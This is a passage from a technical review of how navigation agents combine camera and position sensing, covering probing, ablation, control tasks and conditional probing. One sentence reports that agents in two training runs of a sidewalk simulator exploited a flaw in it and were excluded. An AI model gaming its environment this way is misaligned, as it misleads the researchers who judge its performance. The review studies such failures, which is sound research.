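*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measured how long position persists in the memory of a trained agent, a simulated drone that had to avoid other aircraft. Linear probes could still recover the drone's own position from the hidden state ten steps later, but the information had faded by thirty steps. This agent had learned what to retain, so the figures do not carry over to random networks, but even a memory of ten steps would be long enough for all the inferences above.

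### Removing units from the trained agent

Dwivedi and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed the information decoded from its memory. They used the probes to find the units most relevant to a given fact, then masked those units and had the agent navigate without them.

Removing the 50 units most relevant to reachability, about a tenth of the hidden state, barely affected PointNav performance, while removing just six units relevant to the distance to the goal reduced it drastically. This is consistent with the earlier analysis of rewards, in which avoiding detours earned the agent relatively little.

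The result for the six units is easier to interpret. The agent needed something those units carried, and the obvious candidate is the distance to the goal. But a unit that tracks distance will also tend to reflect progress and the time left in the episode, and the experiment does not separate distance from these related quantities.

The result for the 50 units has at least two explanations. The agent may make little use of the reachability information in its memory, or it may use that information but hold it in so many units that the remaining 462 are enough. Training a new probe on those 462 units could decide between these explanations. If the probe could still decode reachability, the experiment would not have removed the information, and the agent's unchanged performance would not show whether it uses that information. Such redundancy is quite likely, because even random weights spread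 recent readings across the whole hidden state.

Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that relying little on images may help PointNav agents in unseen rooms. The suggestion is reasonable for an agent with an exact position sensor, but relying less on images also makes an agent more vulnerable to errors in the position reading.

### How far the results can be trusted

The steered trajectories made it possible to compare the networks, but put the trained agents in situations that their own policies might never have produced. A person may walk away from the goal to inspect a corner, which a competent PointNav agent would not do. The hidden state on such a detour could differ from any that occurs when the agent chooses its own actions.

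*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) explains why neither kind of data is sufficient by itself. Its agents had to track the state of a hidden automaton, a system that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. A probe trained on an agent's own behaviour can score well because the agent's representation tracks the state, or because the agent stays among a few states that are easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore also probed the agents on random play and reported both results. The equivalent for reachability would be to repeat the iSEE probes on routes the agents chose themselves.

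The paper also has a useful correction for base rates, which matter here because the space behind a walking agent is nearly always free. It defines recovery as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}} ,$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 90% of places directly behind the agent are free, a probe with 92% accuracy sounds excellent but has a recovery of only 0.2. Correlation and AUC, the measures that Dwivedi and colleagues report for ObjectNav, already avoid most of this problem, since a probe that always gives the same answer gains nothing on either.

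The validation set is small, with only 42 trajectories. Each contains many steps, but successive steps take place in almost the same surroundings, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent steps would. Most of the results appear in plots rather than tables, so readers can see which directions the probes predicted better but can only estimate by how much.

The ablations are also hard to interpret because the trained networks had never received such inputs. An image of zeros is not neutral, since it may resemble a dark wall immediately in front of the camera. Random goal readings look like those of an agent jumping around the room, and can disturb the whole hidden state, including the parts that hold visual information. A drop in decodability after an ablation may therefore reflect this disruption as well as the loss of the sensor. The result also depends on whether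 the experimenters train a new probe on the altered hidden states or reuse the old one, which may fail simply because the states have shifted.

These objections weaken any precise estimate of how much each sensor contributed. They matter less for the overall pattern, because disruption alone would not explain why the advantage moved from the front to the back depending on which sensor remained. The untrained controls separately support the pattern without relying on unusual inputs.

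### Later decoding studies

The closest successor to iSEE is an experiment with a PointNav robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to reconstruct a 3 × 3 m occupancy map, which shows free and blocked space, from the robot's memory. The robot also received odometry, so its memory could have drawn on both kinds of evidence described above. The main text includes neither an untrained control nor a version with position alone.

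One result nevertheless suggests that range sensing contributed. The map's errors were largest in the depth sensors' dead zone, the area they cannot measure. If all the information had come from odometry, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to be largest there. How much odometry added elsewhere on the map is unknown. An untrained network given the same sensor recordings would provide a first estimate.

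Several studies decode the agent's own position rather than its surroundings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used linear decoders to recover the position of foraging agents relative to a fixed origin, up to 50–100 steps into the past or future. Accuracy improved during training, which fixed random weights could not explain, and the researchers varied the number of arenas to rule out cues specific to one of them. Decoding future positions does not necessarily show that an agent has a plan, because it can only travel so far in a given number of steps, so its present position already narrows down where it will be. A decoder given only the present position would show how much of the accuracy comes from this limit.

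*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studied a recurrent agent in mazes where it could see only a 3 × 3 block of cells. Because the agent can see whether the neighbouring cells are free, a probe for that information would reveal little about its memory. The study instead looked for a relationship between the hidden state and the shape of whole trajectories, and used targeted perturbations to test whether the structure it found affected behaviour. iSEE's probes alone could not show whether an agent used the information they decoded.

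Another way to keep position readings from influencing the result is to probe a part of the network that never receives them. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), the researchers froze the image encoders of trained agents and tested whether a probe could estimate the goal's relative position and direction from the current view and a photograph taken at the destination. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 2 m and 20°. These encoders receive only images, so any success must come from the images. However, the test does not show what the agent's memory retains or what its policy uses.

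Choosing a suitable prediction target can also prevent misleadingly high probe scores. *DeRep* (2026) compares ways of representing depth images for a robot that must fly or drive through clutter, using a linear probe to predict an expert's movements. Almost any representation would have scored well at predicting the next velocity, because it is largely predictable from the current one. *DeRep* therefore uses displacements further into the future as targets. It also gives every version of the probe the current velocity and the offset to the goal directly, so differences in score have to come from the visual representations. A reachability probe could likewise take recent goal readings as a direct input, to test whether the hidden state adds anything to them.

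Two studies have probed language models for the layout of a grid described in their prompts. These models have no camera or position sensor, but the studies show other ways a location can help a probe. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a linear probe labelled each of 25 cells as free, blocked or not yet revealed. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it labelled 97.9% of cells correctly and recovered the entire map in 79.0% of cases. The paper's baseline, which gives each cell its most common training label, was right for about 61% of cells without access to the model, but never got a whole map right. The recovery formula above gives a value of about 0.95 for the probe's cell accuracy.

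In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe used activations from GPT-OSS-20B and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. Padding extended the smaller grids to a width of 15, so cells with large coordinates were more likely to be padding. A probe could learn this from the coordinates alone. A baseline given only the coordinates would measure the effect.

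All these designs guard against crediting an agent with too much. *LCLA* (2026) illustrates the opposite error of crediting it with too little. It trained a model to use images and language to produce a substitute for the internal representation of a teacher with privileged knowledge of the room's geometry. Linear probes recovered the distance to the nearest obstacle almost perfectly from the teacher's representation (R² = 0.989, where 1 is perfect). When the probes used the substitute instead, R² was close to zero for that distance and for the goal's position and distance.

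When the researchers passed both representations through the same action layer, however, the resulting actions steered in the same direction 84.3% of the time. The agreement was partial, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 for the speeds of the two wheels. Still, the substitute contained useful steering information that the linear probes had missed. A PointNav agent might likewise have learned from its camera when to swerve without storing a map that a reachability probe could detect.

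## Agents trained without vision

Training an agent on position readings alone can show what those readings contribute. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues did this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their blind agents reached goals in unfamiliar buildings about as often as an agent with a depth camera, though by longer paths. The information they had stored about a building also helped a second blind agent cross it more efficiently.

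### Success without a camera

The researchers trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings and tested them in 18 others. Each agent was a three-layer LSTM, and nothing in its design favoured map-making. The position sensor and the agent's movements were exact. In each of the 1,008 test episodes, the shortest path was at least 10% longer than the straight line, so the agent could not walk straight to the goal.

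| Agent | Success rate | SPL | Typical path if the shortest is 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% | about 15 m |
| Wall-following algorithm with hints | 100% | 46.0% | about 22 m |
| Agent with depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% | about 11 m |

The last column divides SPL by the success rate to give a rough average score for successful episodes. The blind agent succeeded slightly more often than the sighted one, but the difference is within the margin of error. The sighted agent trained on more buildings, which may explain some of its advantage in SPL.

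The wall-following algorithm belongs to a family called Bug algorithms, designed for robots whose only information is their location. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets around it. The hard part is choosing left or right. The researchers' version had an oracle that always picked the better side, but its paths were still much longer than the blind agent's, probably because the blind agent had learned from hundreds of buildings how rooms and corridors tend to continue, whereas the algorithm follows the same rule everywhere.

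### Detecting walls by failing to move

The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, although their reward favoured direct paths. According to the researchers, this is because an agent that cannot see and does not know the building can find obstacles only by bumping into them.

The agents had no collision sensor and had to infer collisions from a lack of movement. A linear probe predicted from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. When the researchers restricted the probe to 10 of the memory's 3,072 units, its accuracy was still 96%. The activations of those units formed four clusters: collisions, successful forward steps and two kinds of turn.

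The researchers compared the 98% with 50% for random guessing, a lenient baseline if collisions are rare. If an agent collided on 10% of its steps, the recovery would be 0.8, which is still strong.

An untrained control would be useful here too, since even random networks retain traces of recent readings. But the collision probe was linear, and a successful step can change the coordinates in any direction. No weighted sum of those changes can separate every possible step from standing still, so the network must already have done some nonlinear processing, although random weights might do part of it by chance.

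### How much memory an agent needs

The researchers measured how far back the agents' useful memory went by rebuilding that memory at every step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 m on average. That distance equals only about 356 full forward steps, so many of the other steps must have been turns or collisions.

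The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate, because cutting off a trained agent's memory puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The agent may be somewhere it would never have reached by the actions it still remembers. The researchers therefore also trained new agents with limited memories. These did better than the agents whose memories were cut off after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers were able to train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

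An experiment with a robot arm shows why a short memory causes problems. In *ProDapt*, Pizarro Bejarano, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained policies to move the arm's tip around unknown obstacles using only the tip's position and the torque on it. The standard policies received the last 3, 6, 20 or 50 observations, taken ten times per second. The new policy received the last three observations and the position and direction of up to ten earlier contacts.

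The hardest obstacle was an elbow, in which a slanted wall led the arm towards a long vertical one. In simulation, the policy with stored contacts got round it in 80% of trials, and the others always failed. By the time they reached the end of the long wall, their record of the slanted wall had expired, and they went back and repeated the loop. On a smaller, bucket-shaped obstacle, the policies with 20 and 50 observations succeeded every time, while the policy with stored contacts succeeded in 85.7% of trials. A longer memory helped only when exploring the obstacle took longer than the shorter memories lasted.

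The standard policies also drifted to the right when nothing was in the way, although the human demonstrations did not show this drift. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that it compensated for the policies' lack of memory. An arm that always passes obstacles on the same side does not need to remember which side it has already tried.

### Passing one agent's memory to another

A blind agent could need a long memory to record something simpler than a map, such as which way it has been turning. To test whether the memory contained reusable knowledge of the building, the researchers adapted an experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee collected the food by a more direct path than the person had taken.

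A blind agent walked from a start to a goal. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which made the same journey from the same start. They had trained the second agent to use such memories but had not rewarded the first for storing anything useful to a successor. The second agent achieved an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

Two controls used second agents trained in the same way but given different memories. One memory was empty, and the other came from an untrained network moved along the first agent's path so that it received the same readings. Second agents did no better with the untrained network's memory than with the empty one. Those given the trained first agent's memory scored about 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success than either control.

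Judging by these controls, the memory accounts for about 13 points of the 22-point gain in SPL. A second agent with an empty memory had an SPL of about 72%, higher than the first agent's, partly because the researchers left out the 5% of episodes that the first agent had failed. Leaving these out would by itself raise the first agent's SPL to about 66%. The second agent's separate training may explain some of the remaining difference.

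The researchers call the transplanted memory as valuable as vision, based on a comparison with the best sighted agents, which had an SPL of about 84%. But the second agent benefited from an earlier journey through the same building, while the sighted agents were navigating their buildings for the first time.

The transplanted memory was equally useful for returning from goal to start, so it contained more than a list of actions to repeat. Much of the improvement came from leaving out excursions, in which the first agent had walked into a dead end or a side room and come back. The researchers found at least one excursion in 62% of 216 sampled episodes, and the excursions averaged 8.2 m.

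Second agents also crossed floor that the first agent had not walked on, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, points on the second agent's path were on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the return journey. These distances are little more than one or two forward steps, so most of the new path stayed close to the old one.

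In a further test, a second set of agents learned to navigate with their position sensors set to zero. They had only the transplanted memory and a record of their last action, but they often completed journeys of up to 5 m.

Other researchers have found a similar benefit when a single agent keeps its own memory. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, an agent that reached the goal of a maze went back to the start with its hidden state intact. It took shorter paths on later attempts, which networks with random weights rarely did.

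### Maps in a blind agent's memory

The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from a blind agent's final memory, covering everything within 2.5 m of the agent's path. They scored each plan by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the predicted and the true plan mark as free, divided by the area that either marks as free. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained control. If the two plans mark equal areas as free, an IoU of 32.5% means about half of each plan's free area overlaps the other's.

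This is compatible with the experiments in which reachability could be decoded from untrained networks. The probes in those experiments tested reachability for places close to the agent, where the last few readings are often enough. Planning the whole route also requires readings from hundreds of steps earlier, most of which an untrained network has probably lost.

When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it in the plan, as in a corridor. The agent had never touched the second wall, so the decoder must have learned from other buildings that one was likely.

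The memory was also selective. Another decoder estimated an agent's position 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when given a memory from an unrelated journey. Its errors were larger for positions on excursions, which fits the behaviour of the second agents, as they left out the excursions when they used the memory.

Physical contact can reveal obstacles in more detail. In *PROBE*, Ramesh, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct boxes in a corridor from a four-legged robot's position, joint movements and motor torques, without a camera. The average overlap between reconstructed and actual boxes, measured as intersection over union, ranged across kinds of box from 33% to 50% in simulation and from 20% to 45% on a physical robot. When the robot pushed one box against another, the network could detect the second box, which the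 first would have hidden from a camera.

Position readings helped most with movable boxes, and torque readings with fixed ones. Ramesh and colleagues trained their network on the true positions and sizes of the boxes, so their result shows that the robot's body signals contain this information. The blind PointNav agents, by contrast, learned to store information about obstacles when their only training signal was progress towards a goal.

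### Why sighted agents gave a mixed result

When the researchers repeated the floor-plan experiment on an agent with a depth camera and a position sensor, their two measures gave conflicting results. The trained agent had a lower IoU than the untrained control (40.1% against 42.9%) but a higher balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of free places and the percentage of blocked places that the decoder identifies correctly. The researchers concluded that the experiment did not provide convincing evidence either way.

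An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 43 of 100 places are free.

| Decoder | Free places marked free | Blocked places marked free | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every place as free | 43 of 43 | 57 of 57 | 43% | 50% |
| Distinguishes some places | 27 of 43 | 23 of 57 | 41% | 61% |

The first decoder has no information about the building but has the higher IoU. The reported results are similar, so the untrained control may have scored well mainly because its decoder marked most places as free. If so, the trained agent's memory did contain some information about the layout. Balanced accuracy would be useful for checking the blind agents' plans too.

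Even on this more favourable reading, the sighted agent's memory yielded a poor map, although the agent had a camera in addition to all the blind agent's sensors. The researchers suspect that agents learn to build maps only when they have no easier solution. A sighted agent can look at a doorway again when it needs to, and may store only a rough outline of how places connect. The transplant experiment could not settle the question because sighted agents already take nearly optimal paths, which would leave a second agent little to improve.

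A blind agent's map is poor evidence of what a sighted agent stores. Both receive the same position readings, but only the blind agent has to work out the building's layout from them.

### When coordinates identify the building

The blind agents' coordinates reset in every episode, so the same numbers referred to a different place each time. In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate blind agent in each of three buildings, using global coordinates, which always referred to the same places. Unlike the earlier agents, these did not follow walls. They took almost perfect paths in training, with an SPL of 99% and a success rate of 100%, but never succeeded in new buildings.

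An agent given global coordinates in a familiar building can learn which way to go from each position to reach each goal. It learns where the walls are during training, so it does not have to detect them. This is adequate for a robot that will never leave the building, but for an agent meant to work elsewhere, the coordinates are an extreme shortcut feature. Testing the agent on new goals in the same building would not reveal that it relies on them. The experiment changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it does not show how much each contributed.

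Robot arms can benefit from fixed surroundings in a similar way. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy for simulated household tasks succeeded in 99.6% of trials on one task set with all its inputs and 96.0% without images. The objects in this set changed but their layout did not, so the arm could reach the right place using only its joint readings and the task description. On a set of longer tasks, removing the images reduced success from 85.2% to 31.8%.

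### The sidewalk agent that did worse than chance

*Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired*, a study of outdoor navigation, seems at first to contradict the success of blind PointNav agents. Weiss, Chamorro and colleagues (2019) built a simulator from panoramic photographs of pavements in Montreal, as a step towards aids for visually impaired pedestrians. An agent had 253 steps to find a particular door, and it succeeded when it was at the right spot with the whole door in view. It received images, simulated GPS, and the text of any visible house numbers and street signs.

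| Inputs | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Images, GPS and text | 74.9% | 43.9 |
| Images and text | 58.2% | 32.8 |
| Images only | 57.0% | 32.5 |
| GPS and text | 0.8% | −24.6 |
| None (random walk) | 5.7% | −43.2 |

The agent without images succeeded less often than a random walk but earned a better reward. It may have done so by turning back and forth on the spot. The reward rules deducted 0.2 for a turn away from the correct direction and gave nothing for turning back, because the agent had already faced that way. An agent that kept doing this would lose 0.1 per step on average, or about 25 over the 251 steps that its episodes typically lasted, which is very close to the reported loss of 24.6. A random walk would sometimes reach the door by chance, but it would also lose a full point whenever it stepped away from the goal.

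This agent lacked several things that the blind PointNav agents had. It had no recurrent memory, so it could not notice that a forward action had failed. Its simulated GPS supplied coordinates for the goal but no heading, so without images the agent usually could not tell which way it was facing. It also trained for only 2 million steps, a thousandth as many as the PointNav agents. With their memory limited to a single observation, the blind PointNav agents also almost never succeeded. The sidewalk result is therefore weak evidence that navigating sidewalks requires vision.

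Adding GPS to images and text raised the agents' success rate from 58.2% to 74.9%. The higher figure excludes two of the ten training runs, in which agents had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. When Weiss and colleagues trained agents with GPS errors of 25 m or 100 m, performance fell to about the level of agents without GPS. These agents had evidently learned to navigate using images and text when the position readings were too poor to help.

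The agents' use of images did not carry over to new places. The agent with all three inputs had a success rate of 74.9% when tested on its training streets, with the same 116 doors as goals, but 1.0% on other streets. Images of familiar shopfronts can identify a location just as global coordinates can, so an agent can depend on vision and still have memorised its surroundings.

### What a blind baseline measures

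Researchers had trained agents with missing inputs before the blind PointNav study. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) examined datasets for navigation and for answering questions about images. On every dataset, models with only one kind of input outperformed the baselines published with it, and some outperformed models with all the inputs. The paper recommended that researchers always report results for single-input models. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019) studied agents that follow a conversation about where to go. It replaced the visual features with zeros, the language with an empty input, or both, because an agent that walks at random is too weak a baseline.

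A baseline of this kind measures how much of a task an agent can do without a given input. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has the input, because the two agents learn separately and may solve the task in different ways. A blind agent's success rate of 95.1% is compatible with a sighted agent that ignores its camera or one that depends on it at every doorway. The sighted agent might fail completely if its camera broke, because it never had to learn to detect walls by bumping into them.

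Path length is more informative. If the sighted agent did not use its images, its paths should be about as long as the blind agent's. Its SPL was 20 points higher, which is hard to explain by its larger training set alone. The images therefore almost certainly helped it avoid obstacles, though they may not have helped it track its position at all.

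## Tests that separate vision from position

To find out what a particular sighted agent does with its camera, researchers have to examine the agent's memory, or change its inputs or memory and watch how it behaves.

It makes sense to start with probes, which need only recordings, then run new episodes with altered sensors, and alter the hidden state last. Each test should cover one fact, because an agent may use its camera to avoid walls and its position sensor to find the goal. Most of these methods come from research on language models and image classifiers, so some have not been tried on navigation agents.

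### Baselines for a probe

A probe's score on the hidden state is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as a second probe that receives only the history of position readings and actions. If the second probe predicts reachability as well as the first, the first probe's success is not evidence of visual memory.

For a fair comparison, however, the second probe needs more than raw distances and angles. A trained agent's hidden state may already contain the results of calculations that a simple probe could not do from those inputs. The experimenter can do these calculations in advance and give the probe a record of where the agent has stood and where something stopped it. The record should cover the whole episode, because the agent's memory may also cover it.

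An untrained control measures what training added, but a control described as untrained can include trained parts. In the control for Dwivedi and colleagues' ResNet agent, only the recurrent network had random weights. The image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When noise replaced the position readings, this control predicted reachability about as well as the trained agent.

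The control for the simpler agent had only random weights, and it was worse than the trained agent at predicting whether the space straight ahead was free. The agent had therefore learned something about visible obstacles during training, though this learning was hard to detect while the position sensor was working.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could only learn them by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity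 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task, but much better at memorising. Low selectivity is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The hidden states may already contain what a probe needs for a control task, such as the identity of each word.

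A simple version for navigation would assign a random label, free or blocked, to each combination of floor position and heading. A probe could learn these labels only if its training and test recordings came from the same rooms. Dwivedi and colleagues tested their probes in rooms not used for training, which already rules out this kind of memorisation, but a probe could still infer free space from the agent's movements, which works in any room.

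*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control better suited to this problem. Its probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from one step of a language model's reasoning into another run would succeed. Insertions of states from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same step. The real probes outperformed these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

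For reachability, the experimenter could group moments with the same recent movements, such as two forward steps, a blocked step and a right turn, and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn how often a place is free after those movements, but nothing about what the camera showed. The difference between its score and that of a probe trained on the original labels estimates what the hidden state contains beyond the movements. This difference will include some position information if the groups are too broad, but if they are too narrow, many will contain only one moment and shuffling won't change their labels.

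### Conditional probing

Conditional probing avoids the need for groups. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. The difference in their performance is what the hidden state adds:

$$\text{added information} = \text{loss}(B) - \text{loss}(B, h) ,$$

where B is the baseline, here the position history, and h is the hidden state. The loss is the average number of bits by which a probe falls short of certainty about the right answer, measured on new data. Because the second probe also receives B, the hidden state gets no credit for repeating it and no penalty for leaving it out.

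The numbers in the following example are invented. Half of the places are free and half are blocked, so the label carries 1.00 bit.

| Input to the probe | Loss | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |
| Position history | 0.70 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Hidden state | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Both | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |

The hidden state appears to hold 0.40 bits on its own. Adding it to a probe that already has the position history raises the total from 0.58 to 0.70 bits, a gain of only 0.12 bits. The other 0.28 bits, 70% of its apparent content, duplicate what the position history provides.

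Subtracting the separate scores would give 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 bits, which is close to the right answer here, but this method can be badly wrong. Suppose another agent remembers only obstacles that it has seen and never touched. Its hidden state provides 0.20 bits alone, its position history 0.30 bits, and the two together 0.50 bits. Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 bits, while conditional probing gives the correct answer, 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 bits.

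The choice of method also affected Hewitt and colleagues' results on ELMo. They used its context-independent word vectors as the baseline. The next two layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech when measured by subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing. Much of the apparent loss between the two layers was in information that the word vectors already contained.

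The 0.12 bits in the navigation example might not come from the camera, because the agent may have processed its position readings in a way that the baseline probe could not. A demanding check is to feed the same readings to a trained blind agent and use its hidden state as the baseline. The untrained control also needs conditional probing. If its hidden state added 0.09 bits, training would have contributed only about 0.03 of the 0.12.

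A result of zero would not show that the agent remembers nothing from its images, because the images may have provided the same facts as the position history.

### Places in view and places behind

The iSEE experiments compared places in front of the agent with places behind it. This test is easy to run, but direction only roughly indicates which sensor supplied the information. An agent that has just turned around has its own path in front of it and may have seen the area behind it a moment earlier. A better test would sort places by what each sensor could have detected during the episode.

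| | Agent has stood there or bumped into it | Agent has done neither |
|---|---|---|
| Camera has seen it | Images or position readings | Images |
| Camera has not seen it | Position readings | Only regularities in room layout |

The most informative places to test are those the camera has seen but the agent has never touched. If a probe predicts whether these places are free more accurately than it does for places the agent has neither seen nor touched, the additional information probably came from images. The two groups should lie at similar distances from the agent's path, because floor next to a clear path is usually free whether or not the camera has seen it.

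Places where the agent has stood are all free, so they need a different comparison. The experimenter can mix them with blocked places at similar distances and directions and use AUC as the measure.

### Sensor ablation and retraining

Sensor ablation tests an agent's behaviour directly, but the replacement values can have effects of their own. If an experimenter sets a PointNav agent's distance and direction to the goal to zero, the reading means the agent has arrived, so a competent agent should stop at once and fail. Its success rate would fall to nearly zero even if it could have navigated using an excellent visual estimate of its position.

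Adding noise to the position readings makes the agent appear to jump around, as in the iSEE ablations. Shuffling readings between episodes keeps each value realistic but directs the agent to the wrong places. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which introduces misleading information. Any of these ablations can do both, so a drop in success can reflect both missing and misleading information.

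The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed words from sentences that BERT, a language model, was classifying by sentiment. Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when the words were replaced with zeros than with BERT's mask symbol. BERT had seen the mask symbol in training but not the zeros. The difference was smaller for models that had also trained on inputs with parts removed.

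Restricting replacement readings to plausible values can help. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) finds that shuffling methods that keep altered examples closer to the original data identify important variables much more reliably. A navigation experiment could swap readings only between moments when the agent is at similar distances from the goal. But an agent's actions and images almost determine how its position changes, so a replacement perfectly consistent with them would hardly differ from the true reading.

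Retraining the network without the sensor avoids giving it unfamiliar inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for image classifiers as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". If the retrained network does as well as the original, the task does not require the missing input. As with the blind baselines, this does not show whether the original network used that input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained model is only a surrogate for the original.

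Retraining has another pitfall. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how the shape of the area removed from an image can itself reveal the answer. Similarly, if a position sensor cut out only near walls, an agent could learn that a missing reading means a wall is nearby. To avoid this, the sensor should be absent throughout or fail at random times.

Comparing the original and retrained policies is more informative if the test conditions change too. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) trained robot arms with and without readings of their own state. At untrained heights, average success was 0% with these readings and 85% without them. After horizontal shifts, the figures were 6% and 64%. The cameras provided enough information for the policy without state readings, so poor vision cannot explain the other policy's failures. The policy without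 state readings also needed actions expressed relative to the gripper and cameras that covered everything relevant to the task, so the result does not mean that removing a sensor always helps.

The two tests are more informative together than alone. If an agent fails when its position sensor is ablated but an agent retrained without the sensor succeeds, the task can be done without the sensor, and the original agent either relied on it or was misled by the values that replaced its readings. If both agents fail, the task probably needs the sensor, provided the retrained agent had enough training.

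### Shifting or freezing the position reading

In a cue-conflict test, the vision and position sensors give plausible readings that disagree, and the experimenter observes which one the agent follows. The agent still receives both inputs, so its behaviour is easier to interpret than after an ablation.

Suppose the experimenter adds an offset **b** to the agent's reported position **p**, while the images stay correct. If the agent gives the sensor a weight w and its accurate visual estimate a weight 1 − w, as in the earlier example of sensor fusion, it believes that it is at

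$$w(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{p} + w\mathbf{b} .$$

One test adds a constant offset **b** to the position sensor's reading. Suppose the agent estimates its position by giving the sensor a weight w and vision a weight 1 − w, and both are otherwise accurate. The estimate is then off by w**b**. The agent stops when this estimate matches the goal **g**, so its true stopping place is **g** − w**b**. If the offset is 0.60 m to the east and the agent stops on average 0.54 m west of the goal, w is 0.9. An agent that relied entirely on vision would stop at the goal.

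The offset has to develop during the episode. If it is constant from the first step, it creates no conflict, because the images and readings still agree about every movement and the agent has no visual evidence of where the goal should be. A gradual offset, for instance one that grows by 1 cm per forward step for 60 steps, is better than a sudden jump, which would be unlike anything in training.

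*ERA* (2026) tested an ObjectNav system with position errors that accumulated without correction. After each action, the researchers multiplied the true distance moved by a random factor, added a small random angle to the true turn, and used the result to update the reported position. The images remained accurate, and the researchers scored success from the true positions. At the highest noise level, the final reported position was wrong by an average of 0.96 m, but the system kept 95% of its original success rate. A PointNav agent that trusted such readings would usually miss a goal with a radius of 0.2 m. An ObjectNav agent can see its target at the end, so it does not need accurate coordinates to recognise it.

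Small samples can make such tests look more conclusive than they are. *AVALON* (2026) added increasing noise to a navigation system's odometry on a single 12.81 m route. The system succeeded in five out of five trials without the noise, three out of five with a little, and one out of five with more. If a little noise had no effect, chance alone would still put five of the eight successes in the noiseless condition 22% of the time. The same calculation for the larger amount of noise, with five successes against one, gives 2.4%.

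To test how the agent detects obstacles, the experimenter freezes its position reading for several steps while it walks down an open corridor. An agent that infers a wall when its position reading stops changing should turn aside, while one that relies on its camera should continue. The test should take place well away from the goal, so that the frozen distance to it does not affect the agent's decision to stop.

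An experimenter can hide collisions from the agent by reporting every forward step as successful and correcting the reported position every ten steps. This will rarely affect an agent that avoids obstacles by sight, but one that detects walls by bumping into them may keep pushing against a wall until the next correction.

### Adding an obstacle that only the camera reveals

The clearest test of whether an agent sees obstacles is to place a box in its path. The experimenter runs the same episode twice with the same random seed, once with the box and once without. Until the agent changes course or touches the box, its position readings are identical in both runs. If it changes course before contact, the difference in the images must have caused the change.

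A simulator can also separate the appearance of a box from its physical effect.

| Box in the path | Agent that avoids obstacles by sight | Agent that avoids obstacles by position |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and solid | Turns before reaching it | Turns after bumping into it |
| Visible but not solid | Turns before reaching it | Walks through it |
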